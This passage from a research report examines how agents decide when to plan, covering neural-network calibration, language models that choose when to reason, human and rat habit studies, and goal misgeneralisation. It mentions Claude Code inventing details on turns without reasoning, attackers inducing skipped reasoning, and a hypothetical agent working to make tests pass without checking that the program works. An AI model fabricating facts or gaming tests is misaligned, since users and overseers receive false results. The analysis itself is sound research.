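- (3 × 5 + 20 × 9) / 23 ≈ 8.5 for fetching the key;
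- (3 × 1 − 20 × 0.2) / 23 ≈ −0.04 for planning.

The agent overvalues the key and doesn't plan. Neural networks can generalise in a similar way, because all states share the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the average error over examples that nearly all come from common states.

Finally, if the agent computes the trigger from the cached values, a wrong value can directly prevent planning. In the earlier choice between 10 and 9, Keramati and colleagues' signal made the agent plan when the rival's standard deviation was 1. If the rival's cached value is 6 instead of 9, the signal falls from 0.083 to about 0.000007 and the agent doesn't plan, even if the rival is really worth 12. This can happen however often the agent has visited the state. An error that puts the rival's cached value close to 10 instead makes the agent more likely to plan.

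### Do neural networks know when an input is unfamiliar?

Whether the covariance is positive in practice depends on whether a trained network becomes less confident where it makes more mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. A classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If the classifier is well calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

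Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. As they gradually made the inputs less like the training data, for instance by rotating handwritten digits or blurring photographs, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to unfamiliar data. Most of the networks trained on digits were highly confident even about images that weren't digits.

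Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, did best on most measures, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Most methods were more uncertain about completely different text than about familiar text, but only ensembles consistently showed this increase when the text differed less.

Selective prediction is closer to a trigger, because a model answers when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the input on, perhaps to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on simulated data and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the data became less familiar, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the models became "over-confidently wrong". On a standard image task, temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence using a single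 number, improved calibration but not the choice of which inputs to pass on. Ensembles did improve that choice, because they changed which inputs received the lowest confidence.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found the same problem in 16 image models applied to satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a small classifier on top of each model and added artificial cloud to the test pictures. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost every model became overconfident. On clear pictures, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved the accuracy of the rest, but this benefit shrank towards zero as conditions got worse.

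Their results also give some support to the idea that shared features are a cause. When the researchers degraded the pictures, internal representations changed less in models trained on satellite or aerial images than in models trained on ordinary photographs. The first group also made confident errors more often, on 14% of test pictures compared with 6%. If the representation hardly changes, the classifier on top of it gets little indication that the picture is degraded. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the groups differed in other ways and one model had stable features but was the least overconfident. Calibration was also worst when they trained the classifiers on very little data, as we would expect if scarce experience makes both answers and confidence unreliable.

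These studies are good evidence against relying on a network's own confidence as the trigger in unfamiliar conditions. They are weaker evidence about agents that choose between caching and planning, because none of the models had a planner and a picture obscured by cloud differs from a state that appeared occasionally in training.

### When novelty makes the agent plan

The covariance can also be negative. If Eckhardt and Lee's second coin instead landed tails 60% of the time under the first condition and 40% under the second, the two coins would land tails together in 24% of cases, less often than if they were independent.

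A trigger could work like this second coin by firing more often where cached values are less reliable. Suppose it still misses 10% of errors in common states but only 5% in rare ones. Unchecked errors then fall from 0.42% of visits to 0.12%, slightly below the 0.14% we get by multiplying the averages. The cached values have not changed, so the whole improvement comes from the trigger.

Adding another trigger of the original kind helps less. Even if two such triggers miss errors independently within each kind of state, both will miss 64% of the errors in rare states. Unchecked errors fall only to 0.27%, and 96% of them are in rare states. The second trigger needs to work differently from the first. Similarly, Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to show that developing programs by different methods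 makes simultaneous failures less likely. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, cautions that diversity can be expected to help, but that it is hard to work out how reliable a particular system is.

The simplest trigger of this kind counts visits. An agent might plan whenever it has visited a state fewer than 20 times. This requires only a stored count and doesn't depend on the cached value. But an agent with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to group similar images and count those. If it puts open and locked chests in the same group, the count will be high for both. The agent also can't tell from a count that a familiar state has changed. And when most of the world is new to it, it will plan nearly all the time.

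A detector trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs can replace the count. Some detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples in a network's internal representation. Lehmann and colleagues consider this more promising than using confidence, though they leave open whether it would improve predictions in practice. If the detector uses the same features as the cached values, it will miss the same differences. For example, if those features do not include the state of the lid, the network will place open and locked chests close together. A detector with its own features could detect the difference in the lid, but it might also make the agent plan whenever the walls are repainted. *TrustAgent-RFF*, a 2026 paper on recognising radio transmitters by their signals, makes the general point that an input's dissimilarity to the training data and the correctness of a prediction are not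 equivalent.

Another approach is to build in a prior that returns to ignorance away from the data. In a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing new inputs with old ones, the variance after one exact observation can take the form

variance = σ² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

Here d is the distance from the observation, σ² is the variance before any observation, and ℓ sets how quickly the observation's influence fades with distance. The variance is 0 at the observed point and 63% of σ² at a distance of ℓ. At 3ℓ, the agent is almost as uncertain as if it had seen nothing. A trigger based on this variance will fire far from past experience, provided that d is large for the states that matter, which again depends on the features.

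Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give a neural network a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new ones, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data. They simulate unfamiliar conditions by drawing small samples from the training set, and report much better uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data. Lehmann and colleagues had more mixed results when they put a Gaussian process on top of their image models. They first tried a version whose uncertainty depends on distance, but it was unstable for several models, so they used a linear one. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. For an agent, worse calibration in the common states that make up 99% of its visits could mean more needless planning or more missed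 errors there.

Planning may not correct the cache's errors in rare states, even if the trigger always fires there, because the planner may have learned its model from the same few visits. If the planner repeats half of those errors, the agent plans and still acts on a wrong value in 0.2% of visits. In another 0.1% of visits, it acts on an unchecked error in a common state.

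## Do language models misjudge when to reason?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or write out some reasoning first. Reasoning often improves the answer, but each extra token takes time and computation. The choice resembles the one in the maze, because a direct answer relies on what training stored in the network's weights, while reasoning works something out for the question at hand.

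Some developers now let the model decide when to reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, in the Claude documentation, explains that the model decides on each request whether to reason and how much. Customers can adjust this with an effort setting. At the default, "high", Claude almost always reasons, while at "medium" it may skip reasoning for simple queries. The model has to decide based on what the request looks like. What it learned in training about which requests need reasoning is a cached deliberation estimate, though in the form of a tendency rather than a number anyone could look up.

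### A reward for short, correct answers

Developers can teach this tendency by rewarding correct answers and penalising length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula:

- reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct;
- reward = 0, if it is wrong.

Length is the number of tokens, and γ is a small penalty per token. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards.

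Suppose that a model can answer 99 out of 100 similar-looking questions correctly without reasoning, but the other one has a twist that it would catch only by reasoning. If γ is 0.0001 and reasoning takes 1,000 tokens, the average reward is 0.9 for reasoning every time and about 0.99 for always answering directly. Training therefore favours direct answers, and would do so unless more than one question in ten had a twist. A model that could spot the twist and reason only then would get an average reward of 0.999, but the gain of 0.009 is a weak training signal.

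This reward is also 0 for any wrong answer, whether the mistake is an arithmetic error or the deletion of a company's records, so it gives the model no incentive to think longer when a mistake would be more harmful.

### Training with the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question x with the right answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns

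R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length of z

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the right answer without reasoning, and π(y | z, x) is the probability after reasoning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
2. The formula scores each chain.
3. The researchers discard chains that score below the average for their question.
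4. They train the original model to imitate the chains that remain.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, and each token has a penalty of 0.01 (a value chosen for this example).

| Length of chain | Probability of right answer | Benefit | Penalty | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.80 | −0.39 | No |
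| 100 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 2.00 | −0.44 | No |

The average score is 0.07. The longest chain gives the best chance of a right answer, but the extra 100 tokens add too little.

The probability without reasoning is the same for all four chains, so it cancels out when the researchers compare each score with the average. The filter therefore picks the better chains, but it doesn't test whether reasoning was worthwhile unless one of the chains is empty or nearly empty.

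De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared their method with prompting the model to reason and with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain that leads to a correct answer.

| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
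| 3 billion | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| 3 billion | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| 3 billion | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| 8 billion | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| 8 billion | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margins of error, so the clearer result is the 23% to 32% reduction in tokens. The smaller model also adapted its token use to the question, using 72 tokens on questions that direct prompting got right and 145 on those it got wrong. Meta's own instruction-trained version used nearly the same number on both, 221 and 222.

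On a test covering subjects outside the training set, the 8-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer tokens than with STaR and scored lower (36.4% versus 40.2%). This is consistent with the model reasoning too little in unfamiliar subjects. But the margins of error overlap, and the smaller model scored slightly higher than it did with STaR.

### Choosing how to reason with the first token

A model can also commit to an amount of reasoning before it starts. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. Correct answers in the two shorter modes earned a bonus that shrank with length. For example, a correct answer of 256 tokens earned a reward of 1.25, 1.18 or 1.00 in the three modes respectively,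 while one of 3,000 tokens earned 0.80, 1.00 or 1.00. During training, an answer that exceeded its mode's length limit counted as wrong.

The main difficulty is that one mode tends to take over. A mode with a slight advantage gets chosen more often, so training strengthens it more, until the model hardly tries the others. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports such a collapse in another model, which soon stopped reasoning altogether, even on complex questions. An agent in the maze that gives up planning gets stuck in much the same way. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented such a collapse in their model by forcing it to try every mode early in training and adjusting the reward to favour neglected modes.

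On 500 held-out problems, the trained model was 78.2% accurate, compared with 79.6% for the original, and its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. It used 76% fewer tokens on primary-school word problems but only 12% fewer on problems from a much harder competition. It also used long reasoning more often on problems that human graders had rated harder, although its training did not include those ratings.

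A model that sorts problems well on average can still make serious mistakes on some of them. The brief modes were more accurate than the long one because they received easier problems, but we can't tell from this how many of their wrong answers longer reasoning would have corrected.

An earlier version with two modes failed on a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions were all short, and using more tokens didn't help on the problems the model got wrong, so neither mode had an advantage on any particular kind of problem. The model settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps, and the size of the bonus determined which. A model can learn when reasoning helps only if its training includes problems where the amount of reasoning matters.

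### Agents and routers

An agent that acts over many steps must repeatedly choose whether to keep its current plan or make a new one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this choice in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources. They define the benefit of planning as the expected improvement from replacing the old plan, and subtract penalties for tokens, delay and the instability that constant replanning causes. The agent never calculates this difference. Training rewards it for progress in the game and penalizes it for the tokens in its plans.

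Without further training, a 70-billion-parameter model did better when it planned at intermediate intervals than when it planned at every step or never. Models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. The researchers therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 recorded games with plans at varying intervals, and then used reinforcement learning. It scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the 70-billion-parameter model without further training, and produced 85% fewer tokens.

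That comparison mixes the benefits of learning when to plan with those of practising the game. A better baseline is an agent that had the same two stages of training but never planned, and the planning agent clearly beat it. Without the recorded games, the agent that learned to plan did worse than one that never planned.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which a separate router sends most questions to a fast model and harder problems to a slower reasoning model. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI continued to train it on signals such as how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness. This training can correct some mistakes the router makes in use. But users who don't notice a wrong answer have no reason to switch models,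 so switching rates don't reveal errors like the hidden loss in the maze.

### Too little reasoning

To judge whether a model reasoned too little, we need to know how much reasoning the question required. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines this as the shortest reasoning after which a particular model gets the answer right. If a model needs 300 tokens to get a question right and stops after 50, it has reasoned too little. If it writes 3,000 tokens and still gets the question wrong, the error has some other cause.

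Researchers also call this error underthinking, though *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) uses that word for switching between lines of thought too often. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for abnormally short or skipped reasoning, and notes that attackers can cause this by manipulating inputs. A situation that is rare in ordinary use may therefore become common if somebody benefits from the model's mistake.

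On ordinary tests, models tend to reason more when a problem is harder. *OckBench* (2025) found this across nine OpenAI reasoning settings. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) found the same general relationship, but the number of tokens varied considerably between attempts at the same question. The relationship can reverse on very hard problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three models from early 2025 reasoned for longer as puzzles became more complex, then for less time beyond a certain point, although they had plenty of tokens left. They were failing those puzzles anyway, so it isn't clear that stopping early lost them any correct answers.

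In *m2sv* (2026), models had to match street photographs to maps. Further training made one small model more accurate, but its reasoning became almost the same length on easy and hard examples. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned when to reason.

More direct evidence of misjudgement comes from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which studied models trained to imitate other models' reasoning. Their choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant features of the wording rather than the structure of the problem. When their reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright", they checked their work more, wrote much longer responses and did better on mathematics, even on the same questions. They also reasoned too little on some tasks that needed checking and too much on simple factual questions.

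Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small network to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A\*, a standard search method, then tested it on mazes unlike those in its training data. The number of steps A\* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly. After training on 500,000 mazes from one generator, the network solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator, and its reasoning was longer on harder ones. On mazes from a very different generator, the length of its reasoning no longer tracked difficulty. It solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and sometimes wrote tens of thousands of tokens without reaching an answer.

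The network learned by imitation, with no penalty for length, so it was not directly trained to judge when reasoning is worthwhile. Its most striking failures came from writing too much. The experiment supports the idea that a learned sense of how long to reason can fail in unfamiliar situations, but it gives no reason to expect that models will usually reason too little in those situations.

### Familiar problems with a twist

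Models can also misjudge a problem because it looks familiar. Several groups have made small changes to well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applies. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models. The best were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they recalled the old solution. Prompting for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles.

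Longer reasoning doesn't always help, however. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered primary-school problems, and the performance of the best models of early 2025 often fell by more than 60%. Models that reasoned at length had done better than other models on the original problems, but they did no better on the altered ones.

One reason is that a model can reason at length from a wrong assumption. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. Similarly, a planner that hasn't learned the chest is empty can plan carefully and still fetch the key.

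Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on questions worded like riddles but with no trick. The models looked for a clever solution in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading, but each of the other models looked for a trick in more than a third of trials.

These tests are better evidence that the error exists than of how common it is. The people who simplified famous puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to start again if the models didn't, so the resulting set will have a high failure rate. Many altered puzzles are also easier than the originals, so the model needs to notice the change more than it needs to reason at length. All of these tests use puzzles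 and school problems, so they don't show how models behave in rare situations where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Skipped reasoning in a commercial product

An episode from spring 2026 illustrates the error in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6 began setting its own amount of reasoning in February, as Fortune (2026) reports, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, later complained that its work had got worse. Cherny, the head of Claude Code, read five transcripts from one user and reported on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user's effort setting was already "high".

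The user submitted only five transcripts, and chose them because something had gone wrong. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning, but the user soon reported more poor results with that setting on. Another user found that it helped a lot. The model needed to look up the facts it invented, so reasoning would have helped mainly by prompting it to check.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the wider complaints to three separate changes. One of them lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The lower default can't explain transcripts in which effort was set to high, but it shows that a developer can change how readily a model reasons for many users without changing its weights.

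### Can confidence tell a model when to reason?

A model's uncertainty about its next token could serve as a trigger. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. A system could start reasoning whenever the entropy of a direct answer exceeded, say, 0.3.

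Such a trigger would miss errors that come from familiarity. If a model sees an altered puzzle and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it remembers from the original, the entropy is 0.06 whether or not that answer is still correct. A model's confidence may also be least reliable where it makes the most mistakes, as with the image classifiers tested on unfamiliar data.

The difficulty of the decision also depends on when the model makes it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares choosing a mode before any reasoning with stopping early once reasoning is under way. Choosing beforehand is harder because the model has only the question to go on, and prompt-based methods often fail at it. A system that stops early can check its confidence repeatedly as it reasons, but by then it has already used some computation.

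*AdaThinking-E* uses entropy for another purpose. It regulates the entropy of the single token that selects the mode, so that the model doesn't learn to always choose the same one. Kassenaar and colleagues' model ended with an entropy of 1.04 across its three modes, close to the maximum of 1.10. The model therefore used all three modes across many problems, but this doesn't establish that it was uncertain about any one problem, or that reasoning helped more when it was uncertain.

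Reasoning whenever in doubt isn't a complete solution either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on working out what other people believe or intend. Models tended to fail more often when they reasoned longer, and limiting their reasoning reduced the problem. They did best with a moderate amount of reasoning that varied with the question.

### How far the comparison with planning goes

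Even when a language model answers directly, without writing a plan, it performs a great deal of computation for every token rather than looking up one stored number, and some of that computation may amount to planning. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, their agents wrote fewer plans without doing much worse. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agents had absorbed some planning into their weights.

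Conversely, a model can reason at length without reconsidering what a goal is worth. Suppose a programming agent has learned to value passing tests because programs that passed usually worked. It could write 5,000 tokens about how to make a test pass without checking whether passing still means that the program works. This section's standards would count that as long reasoning, even though the agent never recalculated the instrumental value of passing the test.

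A model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from its mistakes about when to reason, though OpenAI's router is an exception. Reasoning on a random sample of requests would catch some errors in those requests, but the model would keep misjudging when to reason until its developers retrained it. Users can compensate by telling the model when to reason, and Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to messages that involve planning. This only helps if users recognise which requests need reasoning.

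None of these studies measures errors in a model's judgments of when to reason together with errors in its stored instrumental values. De Sabbata and colleagues come closest, by separating the questions that direct prompting got right from those it got wrong. Their smaller model wrote about twice as much on the questions where the direct answer was wrong. This is encouraging because it suggests that the two kinds of error don't usually coincide on ordinary questions. But an average of 145 tokens could include many questions on which the model wrote almost nothing, and a wrong answer to a science question is not the same as a wrong estimate of what a goal is worth.

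## When does an instrumental value go unchecked?

A wrong estimate of when to think can combine with a wrong estimate of what a means is worth, and the result can look like a mistaken goal. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An agent learns a cached value for a means, such as fetching a key, from the rewards that followed it.
2. Only planning or reward feedback corrects that value.
3. In some rarely visited states the means no longer serves its purpose, and the arbitrator does not call for planning.
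4. No corrective feedback arrives in those states.

If all four are true, the agent pursues the means in those states just as it would if the means had terminal value.

They are all true in the hidden large-loss maze, where the agent fetches the key even when the chest is already open and still receives its usual 9. The cached 9 accurately predicts what follows the trip, so experience never contradicts it. The cached 0 for going straight to the chest is wrong, but the agent has no reason to test it.

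The conclusion is only about how the agent behaves in those states. The agent's reward still comes from the chest alone, and it would leave the key behind if it made the plan.

### How well the premises hold

Any reinforcement learner that caches values satisfies the first premise by construction. A person, however, might pursue a useless means because they planned a whole chain of actions, such as fetching the key, walking to the chest and opening it, and are running through it without checking again. If the chest opens after they set off, they will still fetch the key, although they never stored a value for it. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) reports two experiments that separated these explanations, in which people used both cached values and planned sequences. The premise is therefore probably true of people, but a person who pursues a useless means isn't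 necessarily acting on a cached value.

The premise about correction needs two qualifications. First, states in a neural network share weights, so training on one state can accidentally make another state's wrong value better or worse. Second, planning often overrides a cached value without correcting it. An agent that works out that the chest is empty can skip today's trip and still have a value of 9 stored tomorrow, unless it also uses the plan to update the cache, as Dyna does.

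The maze showed several ways the arbitrator can fail to call for planning. The chance of an unchecked error depends on how often these failures occur when a means has become useless, which is much less clear for real agents.

Sometimes the agent does get feedback on an instrumental value. In the visible large-loss version, fetching the key when the chest is open ends in −20. Suppose the agent can tell open chests from locked ones and stores a separate value of fetching the key for each. Both values start at 9, and the learning rate is 0.1. The value for open chests then falls to 6.1, 3.5, 1.1 and −1.0, and the agent stops fetching the key when the chest is open. The correction takes four open chests, or about 400 episodes, and the agent loses 120 during that time.

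If the agent stores one value for both kinds of episode, the correction never happens. Each reward of −20 lowers the value by 2.9, and a few dozen locked chests bring it back to 9, usually before the next open chest. So the agent has to both observe the loss and connect it with the situation that caused it.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

Outcome devaluation experiments are a close test of this argument. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenters then make the pellets unappealing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how they do this, either by letting the rat eat pellets until it wants no more or by making it ill after eating them. The rat then returns to the lever, but no pellets arrive. This deliberately removes the corrective feedback, because the rat can't discover by pressing that the pellets have become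 unpleasant. If it presses less, it must be using its knowledge that the lever leads to food it no longer wants.

Adams (1982) found that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for food after the food had lost its value, although pressing has only instrumental value for a rat. The rats were familiar with the lever, but they had never encountered it together with unwanted food. That combination corresponds to the rarely visited state.

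The result could mean that the rats had a plan available and did not use it, or that long training had destroyed their knowledge of what the lever was for. Evidence from brain lesions favours the first explanation. Dolan and Dayan review studies in which rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extended training. Temporarily inactivating the region also affects whether rats express a habit, which suggests that the region influences which system is in control and that damaging it doesn't just stop a habit from forming.

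Dolan and Dayan also describe a procedure that is more like the open chest. The food keeps its value, but it starts to arrive equally often whether or not the animal presses the lever. Pressing no longer brings more food, so an animal whose behaviour is goal-directed presses less. Unlike the devaluation test, this procedure gives the animal feedback. However, an animal that pressed without ever pausing would have little chance to see that the food also comes when it doesn't press.

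### Do people keep working for rewards they no longer want?

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people. Participants learned to press keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training, and their last two experiments were close copies of Tricomi's.

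| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key for points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
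| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

Longer training did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the experiments. In the shock experiment, after the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, people's responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. The amount of training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on flexibility as if it had one.

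These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants made some responses for outcomes that had lost their value, especially in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits and override them, or that three days is too short to form them. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form.

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also failed to reproduce Tricomi's effect. Both groups found that most of their participants hadn't adjusted to the loss of value, even after one day of training, and concluded that the task creates habits so fast that further training adds nothing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation. Many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later.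 Someone who presses for that reason is planning rather than acting out of habit.

To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money. After training, they told people that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most people in both groups adjusted. Those who didn't had often misunderstood the instructions. In a reanalysis of the two earlier datasets, the snack had again tended to lose less of its appeal for people who kept pressing. The reanalysis was not preregistered and shows only a correlation, but it weakens the claim that people had formed habits in one day.

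Other methods have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that habits grew with the length of training in a mobile app game. Oddly, the people who engaged most with the game, and so practiced most, were more likely to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in the first experiment. Changing the game reduced exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of training slightly less reliable.

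Habits also appeared in the forced-response experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. People gave the old response when they had to react very quickly, but the same people responded correctly when they had more time to prepare. This is good evidence that people carry stored tendencies that planning normally overrides. It is weaker evidence for the premise about the arbitrator, because the experimenters prevented planning, whereas in the argument the agent could plan but doesn't.

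The premise is also hard to satisfy in the human experiments, because the experimenters always announce the change. A person who has just watched someone disconnect the electrodes has an obvious reason to think again. The results suggest that people with enough time usually respond well to a change they know about, but provide little evidence about how people respond when nothing signals that a means has stopped being useful.

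It is also uncertain whether these habits come from cached values. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to a loss of value, while the measure of model-free learning did not predict how well they adjusted. People who fail to adjust may therefore have weak planning rather than unusually strong cached values.

### Goals picked by habit

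So far, this report has described planning and habit as competing for control of an action. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* mentions proposals in which they instead form a continuum or a hierarchy. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, studied a hierarchy in which habit selects a goal and planning works out how to reach it.

In their experiment, people chose between actions that usually led to one of two coloured states, and occasionally to a third. Suppose someone picks an action that usually leads to blue, ends up in the third state by chance, and finds a reward there. A planner has no new reason to aim for blue, because every action is equally likely to lead to the third state. A learner that caches the values of single actions will favour the action it just took, but not another action that usually leads to blue. People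 became more likely to choose that other action, as we would expect if the reward had strengthened the goal of reaching blue.

An agent like this in the maze could have a cached value for getting the key. If someone blocked the usual corridor, it would plan a new route. It might move a box or wait for a door to open. All of this planning would be directed at a key that the agent doesn't need. The premise about the arbitrator therefore has to specify that the agent plans about whether the means is worth having, not just about how to get it.

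### Keys and chests in trained networks

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In an early example, their agent collected every key before opening the last chest. They suggest it may have learned to seek keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and because looking for keys led to high reward in training, where keys were scarce.

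Collecting spare keys did reduce the agent's score, because it delayed opening the last chest. For example, if rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, a 50-step detour reduces the value of a chest from 10 to about 6. The agent couldn't learn from this because its training had ended.

The experiment doesn't show that the arbitrator caused the network to collect spare keys. The network turned each image of the maze into a move and had no separate planner, so it failed to plan only in the sense that an agent with the rule "never plan" does. We can't tell from its behaviour whether a planner would have left the spare keys alone, because a planner mistaken about what earns reward would have collected them too.

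*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how many unusual mazes an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes were the unusual kind. The necessary share depends on the task. When the reward was a piece of cheese that usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough for the agent to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish.

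The researchers also tried choosing training mazes by regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own score. A program kept the mazes with the highest regret and trained the agent on them more often, so a rare maze in which collecting keys was a mistake could come up many times. When the program was given the exact best possible score, the strongest version worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 was unusual to begin with.

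The best possible score is usually unknown, so the researchers also tested an estimate, the agent's highest score so far in that maze. With this estimate, the strongest method did worse than standard training in the key mazes. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate was too low and the mazes seemed to involve little regret. The agent in the hidden large-loss maze has the same problem because it has never received the 39 that would reveal its loss.

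### Is a habit really a goal?

An agent with an unchecked instrumental value behaves *as if* the means had terminal value, but it need not want the means or pursue them as a goal. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, for example, doesn't want lever presses. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, because more planning would help with an unchecked instrumental value but would make an agent that truly valued the means better at getting them.

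One way to tell them apart is to force the agent to plan, with an accurate model and enough time, and see whether the behaviour continues. If the agent fetches keys only because of a cached value, it will stop when it sees from its plan that the lid is open. If it values keys for themselves, it will look for the quickest way to the key. By this test, the errors in the forced-response experiments came from habit, because they went away when people had time to prepare.

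A behaviour that persists when the agent plans may still be instrumental. The people who wanted to save their snacks for later would have kept pressing however carefully they planned, because pressing served a goal the experimenters had overlooked. The test also requires a planner, which Langosco and colleagues' network didn't have.

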